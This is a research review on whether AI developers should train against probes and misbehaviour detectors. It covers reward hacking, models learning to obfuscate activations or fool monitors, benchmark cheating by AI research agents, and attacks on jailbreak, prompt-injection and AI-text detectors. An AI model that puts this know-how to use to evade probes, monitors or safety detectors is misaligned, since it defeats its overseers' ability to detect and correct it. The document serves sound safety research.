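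Suppose the developer instead adds the probe's reading to the loss. Reward hacking is a complicated behavior with causes throughout the network, but the probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent takes a long time to change large circuits, but it can easily rotate one representation slightly. This change, which williawa describes as "just wiggle the activations a bit," lowers the reading while the hacking continues.

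The argument about the 32 attempts is strongest at the start of training. In the worked example, 99.6% of the initial variation in reward comes from the difference between flagged and unflagged outputs, close to the proportion that williawa assumes. Once training has removed the flagged outputs, all of the remaining variation is between good outputs and missed bad ones, and the bad ones get more reward because of their bonus. An accurate probe therefore steers training well at first, but the later direction depends on whether misbehavior still gets more reward than good behavior.

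Mowshowitz, arguing the critics' side, describes a similar sequence. At first the model cheats and gets caught. Under a little optimization pressure it learns to avoid this by not cheating, and under much more it learns to fool the monitor, a strategy that gets more reward but is harder to find in training. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how long developers will train.

In a comment under the post, williawa ranks four methods from least to most favorable: a loss through the probe, a probe in the reward, a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, and a design with separate systems for beliefs and values. Williawa concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligent model that reasons about how to subvert the probe, but expects subversion to be hard, just as a person would struggle to beat a brain scan that detected their lies with 99.9% accuracy.

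### The rotation argument

Williawa's argument is about which change is easier to learn. Another, mathematical argument is that reward training puts no direct pressure on activations. It came up in an exchange over the word "policy". A critic objected that the policy is the neural network, including its internal representations, so training that changes one changes the other. The reply was that two networks with different internals are the same policy if they give every text the same probability.

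The rotation described earlier proves this, since it can make a probe miss a lie that the network tells just as often as before.

*The Story So Far* warns that an AI can "trivially evade" a linear probe by rotating or dispersing the concept the probe detects. Defenders of probe rewards agree that a network that evades the probe this way exists, but they deny that a reward moves the model toward it.

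This is because the probe's score affects only the number that multiplies ∇log π(y) in the score-function term. A small rotation changes no text's probability, so ∇log π(y) is perpendicular to the direction of the rotation for every text y, and any weighted sum of these gradients is too. The update therefore has no component in that direction, even if a rotation would remove every penalty. A loss differentiated through the probe can have a slope in that direction, which gradient descent would follow.

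When the probe reads the model in training, the rotated network scores higher on the developer's objective because it gets fewer penalties for the same lies. Reward training doesn't follow the part of the gradient that leads to the rotated network. For the two networks to score equally, the reward must depend on the text alone, as it does when the probe reads a frozen copy.

The proof also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the update for each weight separately, and the rescaled step may include some rotation. But the rescaling isn't based on whether that rotation would lower the probe's reading, so any benefit to the model would be accidental.

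*Toy model of activation obfuscation* notes that rotation works only against a fixed probe, since a new probe fitted to the rotated activations can find the concept again. The post then tests whether a network can hide something more thoroughly, by training a small one with a loss through a probe that is refitted every two steps. The network learned to hide a value from linear probes at one layer and recover it at later layers. It needed that value to perform its task, so it had no honest alternative. The result shows that training through gradients can produce more thorough evasion than rotation, at least in a small network, but not how often it would do so when an honest solution is also available.

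### When text and activations share weights

The rotation argument rules out changes that leave every text's probability the same. But most changes during training alter texts' probabilities and the activations together, because the same weights produce both.

For example, this can defeat a probe in a model with a single weight w. The model writes a bad text with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and a good text otherwise. The probe's reading on the bad text is w, and it flags that text when w is above 0.5. It never flags the good text. As in the worked example, the bad text earns a bonus of 1 but loses 5 if the probe flags it, and the good text earns 0.

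At w = 2, the model writes the bad text 88% of the time and the probe flags it. The net reward is −4, so training lowers w. When w falls below 0.5, the probe stops flagging the text, the net reward becomes 1, and training raises w again. With small steps, w stays close to 0.5. The model then writes the bad text 62% of the time, and the probe flags it in only about a fifth of those cases. The probe now misses most of the bad texts, even though no gradient has passed through it.

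A frozen copy would prevent this. Its reading on the bad text would stay at 2, the penalty would remain, and training would push the bad text's probability toward zero. The example also depends on the direction in which the reading moves. If lowering the bad text's probability had raised the probe's reading, the flag would have stayed and the reward would have worked as intended. In a network with billions of weights, nobody knows in advance which way a reading will move. The critics are right that activations can change without a gradient through the probe. The defenders can still reply that such changes are side effects and that no part of the update is aimed at fooling the probe.

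Experiments are needed to measure how large the side effects are. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that models trained on probe rewards evaded the probes partly because their activations changed, even on identical text.

The critics also point out that a language model's activations affect what it writes next and depend on what it has already written. A model might learn to open with a long justification that changes its activations by the time it tells the lie. This is text-level evasion, because the same justification would also change the original model's activations. So some of what critics call obfuscated activations is compatible with the defenders' claim.

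*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, considers what would happen if the weights were not shared. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training language models on interpretability tools in the obvious way is almost certainly a very bad idea. But the human brain seems to do something similar. People can feel good because they believe that a distant friend is happy, so something in their learned picture of the world triggers the reward. Byrnes argues that this can work because the brain, unlike a language model, stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes desires but doesn't directly change the beliefs that triggered it.

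Byrnes later added that evasion can take hold even with the division. Suppose a system could deceive in a way that triggers an alarm or in a way that does not. No gradient would create the second plan, but if the system happened on it by chance, the reward would lead the system to repeat it. A plan partway toward it might also earn some reward, and the system could then develop the full plan from there. This weakens the exception that the critics allow for nearly perfect probes, because even if training never samples a complete evasion, it may sample a lie that lowers the probe's score a little and build on that.

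### Whether to use internals in training

*Goodfire and training on interpretability* says that Goodfire's plans appear to be a case of the most forbidden technique. Its author was unsure whether Goodfire's idea of splitting the gradient into meaningful components and choosing which ones to apply made a real difference. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that the research should be done. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces much of his argument, along with objections to it.

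Nanda argues that developers want some things that are hard to specify, such as a model doing something for the right reasons or behaving well even when it doesn't think anyone is watching. A model's internals may reveal these things more clearly than its outputs. Nanda also says that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior. Current convention allows training on outputs but not on the chain of thought. Nanda, however, sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on internals. Whether doing so is safe depends on facts that nobody has established, including how much harder a probe is to break when gradients don't pass through it.

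Nanda also argues that whether a probe holds up depends on the task, because gradient descent tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn. The probe has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but if the model can also do well honestly, the probe only has to be harder to break than honesty is to learn. This is close to williawa's argument but applies to losses as well as rewards, so on this view the task matters at least as much as whether the probe is used in a loss or a reward.

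Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, objected that there is a reason for the convention. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals. But if bad behavior seems to disappear after training on the internals, they may just be obfuscated, and the developer has nothing further upstream to check. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

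Nanda replied that interpretability has several tools. If a linear probe for one concept breaks, nonlinear probes and probes for other concepts may still work. This argument depends on the tools failing independently. If the conjecture about spreading evasions is correct, a probe reward might damage several of them at once. Nanda is more worried about developers who refit a probe throughout training, because the model may then become hard to probe at all. If the probe stays frozen during training, a developer can probably fit a new one afterward.

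Another participant pointed out that companies already do something similar when they train chatbots. Their reward models are often language models with a linear layer that converts the last activations into a score, so they are almost the same as probes. But a reward model usually reads its own activations, which don't change as the chatbot trains. The comparison is therefore a better argument for rewards from a probe on a frozen copy than from a probe on the model in training.

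### Predictions on which the views part

The two positions lead to different expectations about experiments that use the same probe, task and starting model:

| Comparison | If the routes lead to the same evasions | If the routes differ in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training for longer | Activation-level evasion grows toward the level that gradient training produces | A clear gap remains |
| Running the evasive texts through the original model and probe | The probe flags many of them, so the activations have changed | The probe misses most of them, so the text has changed |
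| The same task reward with no probe | Activations drift away from the probe less than they do with the probe in the reward | Activations drift about as much |
| A frozen copy in place of the live model | Less evasion, since changing the activations no longer pays | Little difference |

The conjecture about spreading evasions needs a separate test with held-out probes, on models that have learned to evade the original probe equally well, some through gradients and others through rewards. If more of the held-out probes miss the evasions learned through rewards, the two routes differ in kind and reward training is the more dangerous one, which neither side's main argument predicts.

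The choice of experiment can also favor one side. Critics expect activation-level evasion to appear late, so a short run that finds none is weak evidence against them. Defenders expect the model to learn honest behavior when that behavior can earn a good reward, so a task that rewards only the behavior the probe detects is a poor test of that claim. The same task is still a fair test of the claim about activations, because the gradient term is missing whether or not the model has an honest alternative.

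## The case for filtering instead of training

Instead of training on a detector, a developer can run it only on the finished model and discard the model if it fails the check. This is filtering applied to whole models instead of texts, and engineers call it validation. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that validation is fundamentally different from optimizing against the detector, though many engineers assume it is only a gentler way of doing so. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes his argument, which rests on a small example.

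### MacDermott's example

A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that has the goals its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around because any misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes.

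Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model without using the test, and runs the test once at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass. So half of the passing models are aligned. Aligned models pass 9 times as often as misaligned ones (90% versus 10%). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this likelihood ratio, which gives even odds.

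Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the training loss for failing the test. MacDermott puts the chance that a passing model is aligned at about 10%, the same as before the test. Training changes the misaligned models that would have failed just enough that they pass, and they stay misaligned. Every model then passes, so passing is no evidence of alignment.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule and the numbers in the example. The 10% is a judgment about the path training takes, as MacDermott acknowledges. Bayes' rule still holds after a penalty, but applying it requires the pass rates of models trained with the penalty, which the example doesn't give.

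A little algebra shows how much depends on this judgment. Without a penalty, 81% of all models are misaligned and fail. Suppose the penalty makes every model pass, leaves aligned models aligned, and turns a share c of that 81% into aligned models, while the rest only learn to pass. The share of aligned models is then

10% + 81% × c

MacDermott's 10% is the case where c is zero. The penalty does as well as filtering at c = 49% and better above that. It also needs only one training run.

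The value of c depends on how much lower the original loss is for the failing model than for the nearby passing one, so the short distance between them does not determine it. A small penalty changes nothing if the difference in loss is large, but it can move a model to the passing version if the losses are about equal. The value of c also depends on how far away the aligned models are and whether the penalty leads toward them early in training, before bad behavior becomes entrenched.

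MacDermott illustrates the intuition with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test for this by asking for the translation of one phrase. One asks strangers in the street, and the first who can answer probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, and gets people who have looked up the translation. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it, applies to the poster but not to asking strangers.

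### What retraining costs

The expected number of training runs until one passes is 1 divided by the pass rate. In the example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average and has a one in seven chance that the first ten all fail. If a run costs $10 billion, the expected bill is $56 billion. A developer who can afford only three runs has a 45% chance of getting a model that passes. Releasing a failed model instead would be worse than releasing an untested one, because only 1.2% of failed models are aligned.

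The cost rises when alignment is rarer or the test is stricter. This table assumes that 90% of aligned models pass:

| Models that are aligned before testing | Misaligned models that pass | Expected runs until one passes | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.3 | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 53 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 | 0.9% |
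| 0.1% | 0.1% | 527 | 47% |

If a test passes one in ten misaligned models, a developer who retrains until a model passes needs at most ten runs on average, however rare aligned models are. But when aligned models are very rare, the model that passes is almost certainly misaligned. Reaching even odds that it is aligned takes a number of runs that grows in proportion to the rarity of aligned models.

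MacDermott accepts a pessimistic version of this objection. If 1% of training ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass a detector, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, or about 2%. The reply is that several decent detectors can together provide as much evidence as one very good one, because the likelihood ratios of independent detectors multiply. Starting from 1%, a model must pass seven detectors with a ratio of 2 before it is more likely aligned than not. But if each detector passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, less than 1% of models pass all seven, and the developer should expect to need about 118 training runs to get one that does. Detectors trained on similar data also may not be independent.

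MacDermott argues that a company whose detector finds misalignment can throw the model away and try something else. This responds to the view that the company can only halt AI development, which MacDermott considers implausible, or train against the detector. MacDermott does not go as far as concluding that filtering will work.

### Ideas that fail together

The 50% figure depends on each idea having an independent 10% chance of working. A commenter objected that the chances are probably linked, with many ideas working if alignment is fairly easy and almost none working if it is hard.

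Filtering can lose its whole benefit if the ideas tend to work or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually get one in either case, so the final model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with MacDermott's penalty. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if the pass comes after one failure and 1.2% if it comes after two, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works.

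MacDermott replied that even if alignment is easy, some ideas will fail, and testing helps whenever some ideas work and others don't. This is right, but the benefit may be small. If there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do, an idea picked at random still has a 10% chance of working, and retraining until a model passes raises the chance of success to 18%. A developer should treat repeated failures as a reason to doubt the list of ideas rather than as bad luck.

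Shortening the retries makes the problem worse. To save compute, a developer can go back to a saved checkpoint and repeat only the last stage of training. But if an earlier stage caused the misalignment, every retry inherits it.

### Ordinary training is not neutral

Another objection is that ordinary training already affects the results of alignment tests before developers use them as filters. Developers train on things that correlate with these tests, such as people's ratings of a model's answers. If the test is to ask a model whether it is honest, and raters prefer models that say they are, misaligned models will learn to pass even if no one adds a penalty for failing. The estimate that 90% of misaligned models fail the test therefore has to come from models trained the way the developer actually trains them.

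The same objection can favor training on the test. The odds that a model is aligned after it passes are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and a change in training can affect both. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless. Then 60% of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 50% under filtering. Whether any real test would have this effect is an empirical question, and it is the earlier question about c in another form. After training on the test, the developer can no longer use it to find the 40% of models that are misaligned. Filtering has a similar limit, because the test cannot separate aligned from misaligned models among those that pass, so the developer needs a second detector either way.

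### When results guide the next attempt

Real developers choose their next idea based on how earlier models did, not at random, and they often aim for the highest score instead of a bare pass. MacDermott concedes this but thinks validation still involves a good deal of random trial, and that overfitting to a validation set is in practice a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a holdout set, data kept back for checking results, gives a fair estimate only if whatever is being tested doesn't depend on that set. This condition fails once earlier results on the holdout influence what the analyst tries next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to Kaggle contests, where entrants could submit many models against the same test data.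 Their scores on that data were frequently better than their scores on data used only once.

The damage depends on how much the analyst learns from each check. If everything learned so far fits in k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories. If the next analysis has a probability of at most β of giving a misleading result for any one history, the overall probability of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏβ. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts allow 1,024 histories, and a single score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places allows about as many.

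This is why methods for reusing a holdout limit the feedback they give. One method from Dwork and colleagues compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout. If the two agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, the analyst gets a figure with noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes returning only "true" or "false" and keeping a separate holdout for published figures.

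MacDermott's procedure reveals very little by this measure. If the developer uses only the verdicts and stops at the first pass, there is only one history that can lead to another attempt, in which every earlier attempt failed. The chance of being misled therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of attempts, like the n-fold bound on best-of-n. A developer who reads the failed model's flagged answers learns far more than one bit and loses this guarantee.

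These bounds are most useful when β is tiny, as it can be for a fluke in a large sample of test prompts. A detector's blind spots are a bigger problem. In MacDermott's example, each attempt has a 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes, so by the twelfth attempt the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Limiting feedback does not help with a detector that consistently misses one kind of misbehavior.

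In a large experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. An agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, and used the model's scores on three to five benchmarks to choose the next method. It never saw the test examples. The combined score was a geometric mean, so it fell to zero if the model did no better than the untrained one on even one benchmark.

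The researchers had two further checks. They chose among the leading methods using a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. They used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, only to evaluate methods, not to select them. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems, and the chosen methods did better on almost every Petri comparison. So tuning on the benchmarks mostly produced real improvement. But when the agents tuned on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

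The winning scores were also biased upward, because each was the best of about 150 noisy results for its problem. If 150 equally good methods each had a standard error of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." The study is encouraging about problems that benchmarks can measure, but it is weaker evidence about models that hide their misbehavior. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

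*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares repeated tweaking to testing many hypotheses at once. One standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so ten tests at an overall 5% get 0.5% each. But Dwork and colleagues warn that corrections for a fixed list of tests don't cover a list that changes with the results. Millidge's other suggestions, which avoid this problem better, are to examine models more closely the more rounds of tuning they have had, and to keep some tools that nobody ever trains on and abandon the whole process if any of them raises an alarm.

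### Between a final check and a loss term

Most development falls between using a detector for one final check and using it as a penalty in the loss. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that current alignment training relies heavily on human iteration and review, and he recommends using interpretability to create more feedback of this kind. Any detector whose results inform this process exerts selection pressure on the model.

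In one online discussion, a participant ordered the possible responses to an alarm by how much pressure they put on a model to hide its thinking:

- Halt development altogether and look for a different way of building AI, which puts the least pressure on the model.
- Work out what went wrong inside the model and change the training to fix it.
- Tune the training method until the detector raises fewer alarms, without using the detector in training itself.
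- Make the alarm rate a term in the loss.

The participant thought all of these create some pressure, but saw no point in building a detector if nobody will act on its alarms.

Fixing a cause puts less pressure on the detector than tuning does because the developer has a reason other than the alarm rate to expect the change to work. If a model cheats because a programming task has a bug, repairing the bug removes the opportunity whether or not a monitor would have noticed the cheating. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests a similar approach to bad behavior in general. A language model would describe the flagged behavior, derive a principle from it and use the principle to train the model. This might also discourage versions of the behavior that the detector misses.

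When alarms drop, it is hard to know whether a fix worked. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues more broadly that people can probably fix the problems they can see, so the most dangerous cases are those in which the cycle of trying, checking and correcting fails.

Filtering training data once is another intermediate practice, but it does not always work. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to exploit flaws in its tasks. The researchers removed the examples of cheating from the model's outputs and trained a second model on the rest, but the second model still cheated and became misaligned. This may be because the remaining examples carried traces of the first model's habits that no filter for cheating would detect.

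The participant who ordered the responses would have developers train on almost none of the detectors, tune on some and keep the best ones to warn that alignment is failing. Others would train on more of them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors training on several detectors of different kinds, arguing that fooling all of them at once may be harder to learn than behaving well. It points out that parents don't usually withhold lessons in good behavior so that they can use them as tests later. Critics in its comments want developers to keep at least one detector out of training, as Schoen did, and to avoid training on anything similar to it.

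In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used Petri only as a held-out check. In a later trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, with the Petri score as the target to maximize. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, against 72% for the released model. That is a large gain from little data, but the Petri score is weaker evidence of alignment here than in the main experiments because the search was optimizing for it.

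A developer can also turn a reserve detector into a target unintentionally. If the detector flags a model and the developer retrains until it no longer does, the detector has become a filter, and the developer needs a new held-out detector to test the final model.

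## Attacks with and without gradients on classifiers and text detectors

Critics of probe rewards expect an optimizer without gradients to find the same evasions as one with gradients, but more slowly. Security researchers have studied a version of this question for more than a decade, because attackers usually cannot see inside the filter they want to fool. Most of their experiments keep the detector fixed and change only its input, which separates the effect of access to the detector's internals from the effects of retraining a model.

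### Four ways to attack a fixed classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier get it wrong. With full access to an image classifier, an attacker can find one by gradient descent on the pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward the wrong answer the attacker wants. The constant c balances the size of the change against the chance of success. The attack computes the gradient, moves every pixel a little and repeats.

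Small changes can be enough to evade a detector because their effects add up across an image's many pixels. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each value moves by 0.005 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 7.5, although nobody could see the difference. If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.02.

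An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient. To find the slope for one pixel value, the attacker raises it slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the two scores. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a full estimate takes 6,144 queries, and an attack of 100 steps takes more than 600,000. The attacker can save queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions, much as evolution strategies do with weights. Fifty such directions take 100 queries. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the resulting step lowers the score about 13% as much as a true gradient step of the same length.

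An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts can search along the boundary between inputs that pass and inputs that fail. The search starts from an input that passes, such as an unrelated picture, and moves toward the picture the attacker wants to pass. Repeatedly halving the distance between the two locates the boundary to within a thousandth of that distance in ten queries. The attacker then tries small random steps from that point and roughly estimates the slope from which directions pass more often. This estimate takes many queries because each one returns only a yes or no.

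The remaining method, transfer, needs few or no queries to the detector. The attacker trains a substitute for the detector, uses the substitute's gradients to find inputs that evade it, and tries those inputs on the real detector. This works because separately trained models often make the same mistakes.

### Ten detectors of altered images

By 2017, some researchers were trying to detect and reject altered images because it was so hard to make classifiers label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attack ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner wrote a loss for each detector and followed its gradient, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

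One method retrained the classifier to put altered images in a separate category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the altered images that were not designed to evade it. An attacker with access to its gradients succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured as a distance across all pixels, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Carlini and Wagner also tested the same defense against an attacker without access to the real gradients. They gave the attacker and the defender separate halves of the training data, so the attacker had to rely on a substitute. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, almost as often as with the real gradients, but the average change more than doubled, to 5.3. The defense added very little to this, since transfer between two undefended classifiers already took a change of 5.1.

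Another method read the classifier's inner layers, as a probe does. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, it caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of normal images. Evading it by following its gradients required changing the image 34% more, but the change was still too small to see. Attacks built against a substitute detector also fooled the original 84% of the time, or 98% if the attacker allowed a further 28% of distortion.

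Attacks that used gradients did not always succeed. One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first gradient attack, which failed because the loss varied too much in size for any single value of c to work. An attack with a different loss defeated the detector. A gradient attack may therefore fail because the loss was poorly chosen rather than because the detector is robust.

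### Defenses that only hid their gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR machine learning conference. The designers of each had argued that it could withstand attackers with full access. Seven of the defenses relied on making their gradients useless, in some cases unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

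One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones and four zeros, so a small change in the pixel has no effect and the slope is zero, as it is for a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers kept the real encoding when they ran the classifier but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%. A model with similar training but no encoding kept about 50%, so the defense had made the classifier more vulnerable.

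Other defenses added randomness, so each gradient reflected only one random draw. Averaging the gradients over many draws defeated these defenses. The designers of one had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third group of defenses used computations so long that gradients shrank to nothing or grew without limit during backpropagation, and the researchers found ways to avoid differentiating through them.

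One warning sign of hidden gradients is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. An attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients, so the best attack with full access is at least as strong as the best one without it. Thermometer encoding showed this sign from the start. Its designers' gradient attack left accuracy at 80%, while images transferred from another model reduced it to 67%. Other signs are that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or that some attacks fail even with no limit on how much they change the image. But gradients may still be hidden when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat a list of five signs as a conclusive test, although it misses some cases.

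This history supports the critics of probe rewards in one respect, because a detector still makes mistakes when its gradient is withheld, and other methods can find them. But the comparison with reward training is imperfect. In the image attacks, the hidden gradient concerned the input, which the attacker could change and test directly. Estimates from scores or verdicts therefore approximate the gradient's direction and naturally lead to the same evasions, though they take more queries. In reward training on a probe, the missing gradient concerns the weights, and sampling more texts does not estimate it. The image results are thus good evidence that rewards can lead to text-level evasion, but weak evidence about activation-level evasion.

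### Four kinds of attack on language-model defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a calendar entry. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

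The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. For reinforcement learning, they trained a language model to write attacks, giving it 32 sessions per example and five attempts per session, with a score after each attempt. For search, a language model rewrote the more promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. More than 500 people took part as human attackers in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

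| Attack | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | A prompt optimized to prevent jailbreaks | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | The same prompt | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | A model trained to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Search using detector scores and verdicts | Four prompt-injection detectors guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% for one, 90% or more for three |
| Search | 29 scenarios shared with the competition | 69% |
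| People, counted as one team | The same 29 scenarios | 100% |

Only the first two rows compare gradients with rewards on the same defense, and a difference of two percentage points on one defense is almost no evidence of which is stronger. The researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, so the table doesn't rank the attacks. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, whereas the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

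The detectors increased the number of queries an attack needed, but not by much. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. With any one of the four detectors in place, the median was between 21 and 46. These medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded, so they understate the difficulty of the others. Two of the detectors, including the one that held the search to a 71% success rate, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%. That detector's apparent robustness may therefore come partly from a threshold too strict for practical use.

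One of the reinforcement learning runs resembles what critics of probe rewards predict for rare evasions. Against other defenses, the attacker's scores rose gradually. In this run, they stayed low until midway through training, when the attacker happened to find a few prompts that partly got past the defense and quickly refined them into one that worked. A low success rate early in training is therefore poor evidence that a defense will hold.

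The attacker also learned to exploit its own reward. In one case the goal was to make the target model print a certain phrase, and repeating a string many times raised the score but revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

They also found that a success-or-failure signal gave the search so little information that it became almost random. Instead, they had a second language model grade the attempts from 1 to 10. An operator who publishes only verdicts may therefore gain less protection than expected, since attackers can build their own score from whatever else the system reveals.

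### Why gradients help less with text

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a gradient measures how the score would change if these numbers moved slightly. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but can change text only by replacing whole tokens, and a replacement's embedding may be far from the original's.

Suppose a score depends on one embedding value z as 0.8 − 0.5z + 0.6z², and the current token has z = 0, where the slope is −0.5. If the attacker could increase z by 0.01, the score would fall to about 0.795, as the slope predicts. But if the nearest available token has z = 1, the slope predicts a score of 0.3 while the real score is 0.9, so an attacker who follows the gradient makes detection more likely.

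Gradients can still narrow the choice. A 20-token passage, with a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 640,000 possible one-token replacements. A single gradient can rank them all approximately, and the attacker then tests the most promising ones. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on prompts, works roughly this way. Nasr and colleagues note that it uses 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimize 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, whereas their own search often succeeded within a few dozen. They call current gradient attacks on prompts unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

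The search also benefits from having a language model propose its changes. The model can use patterns of plausible writing it learned in training, while a gradient contains only local information about the score. GCG typically produces strings of tokens that make no sense to a reader. Many of the successful texts from the search looked like routine notes, and the detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging many more legitimate notes. This difference may be due more to the language model than to the lack of gradients.

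Attacks without gradients often do better against language models than attacks with them. By the test that Athalye and colleagues proposed for images, a language model therefore looks like a defense with hidden gradients, though the effect comes from the discrete input and needs no deliberate design. Surviving GCG, which relies on gradients, is thus weak evidence that a defense works. Discrete tokens do not protect a probe from a developer who trains the model with gradients passed through the probe, because weights and activations change continuously.

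### Training a model on a text detector's scores

Two studies of detectors for AI-written text are more relevant to the dispute over rewards, because in both the optimizer changes a model's weights. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, used only the detector's scores.

They had Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, continue each short opening twice, and marked the continuation that the detector rated more human as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. The formula's constant, β log Z, cancels when one text's reward is subtracted from the other's, so training can directly increase the reward difference within each pair, without a separate reward. No gradient passes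 through the detector, and only the order of the two scores matters. The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores, but it worked much worse.

The main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Training the text generator to evade detection reduced the AUROC of an OpenAI detector based on the language model RoBERTa-large from 0.84 to 0.63. The generator still predicted human-written web text almost as well as before, with its perplexity (lower is better) rising from 8.7 to 9.0.

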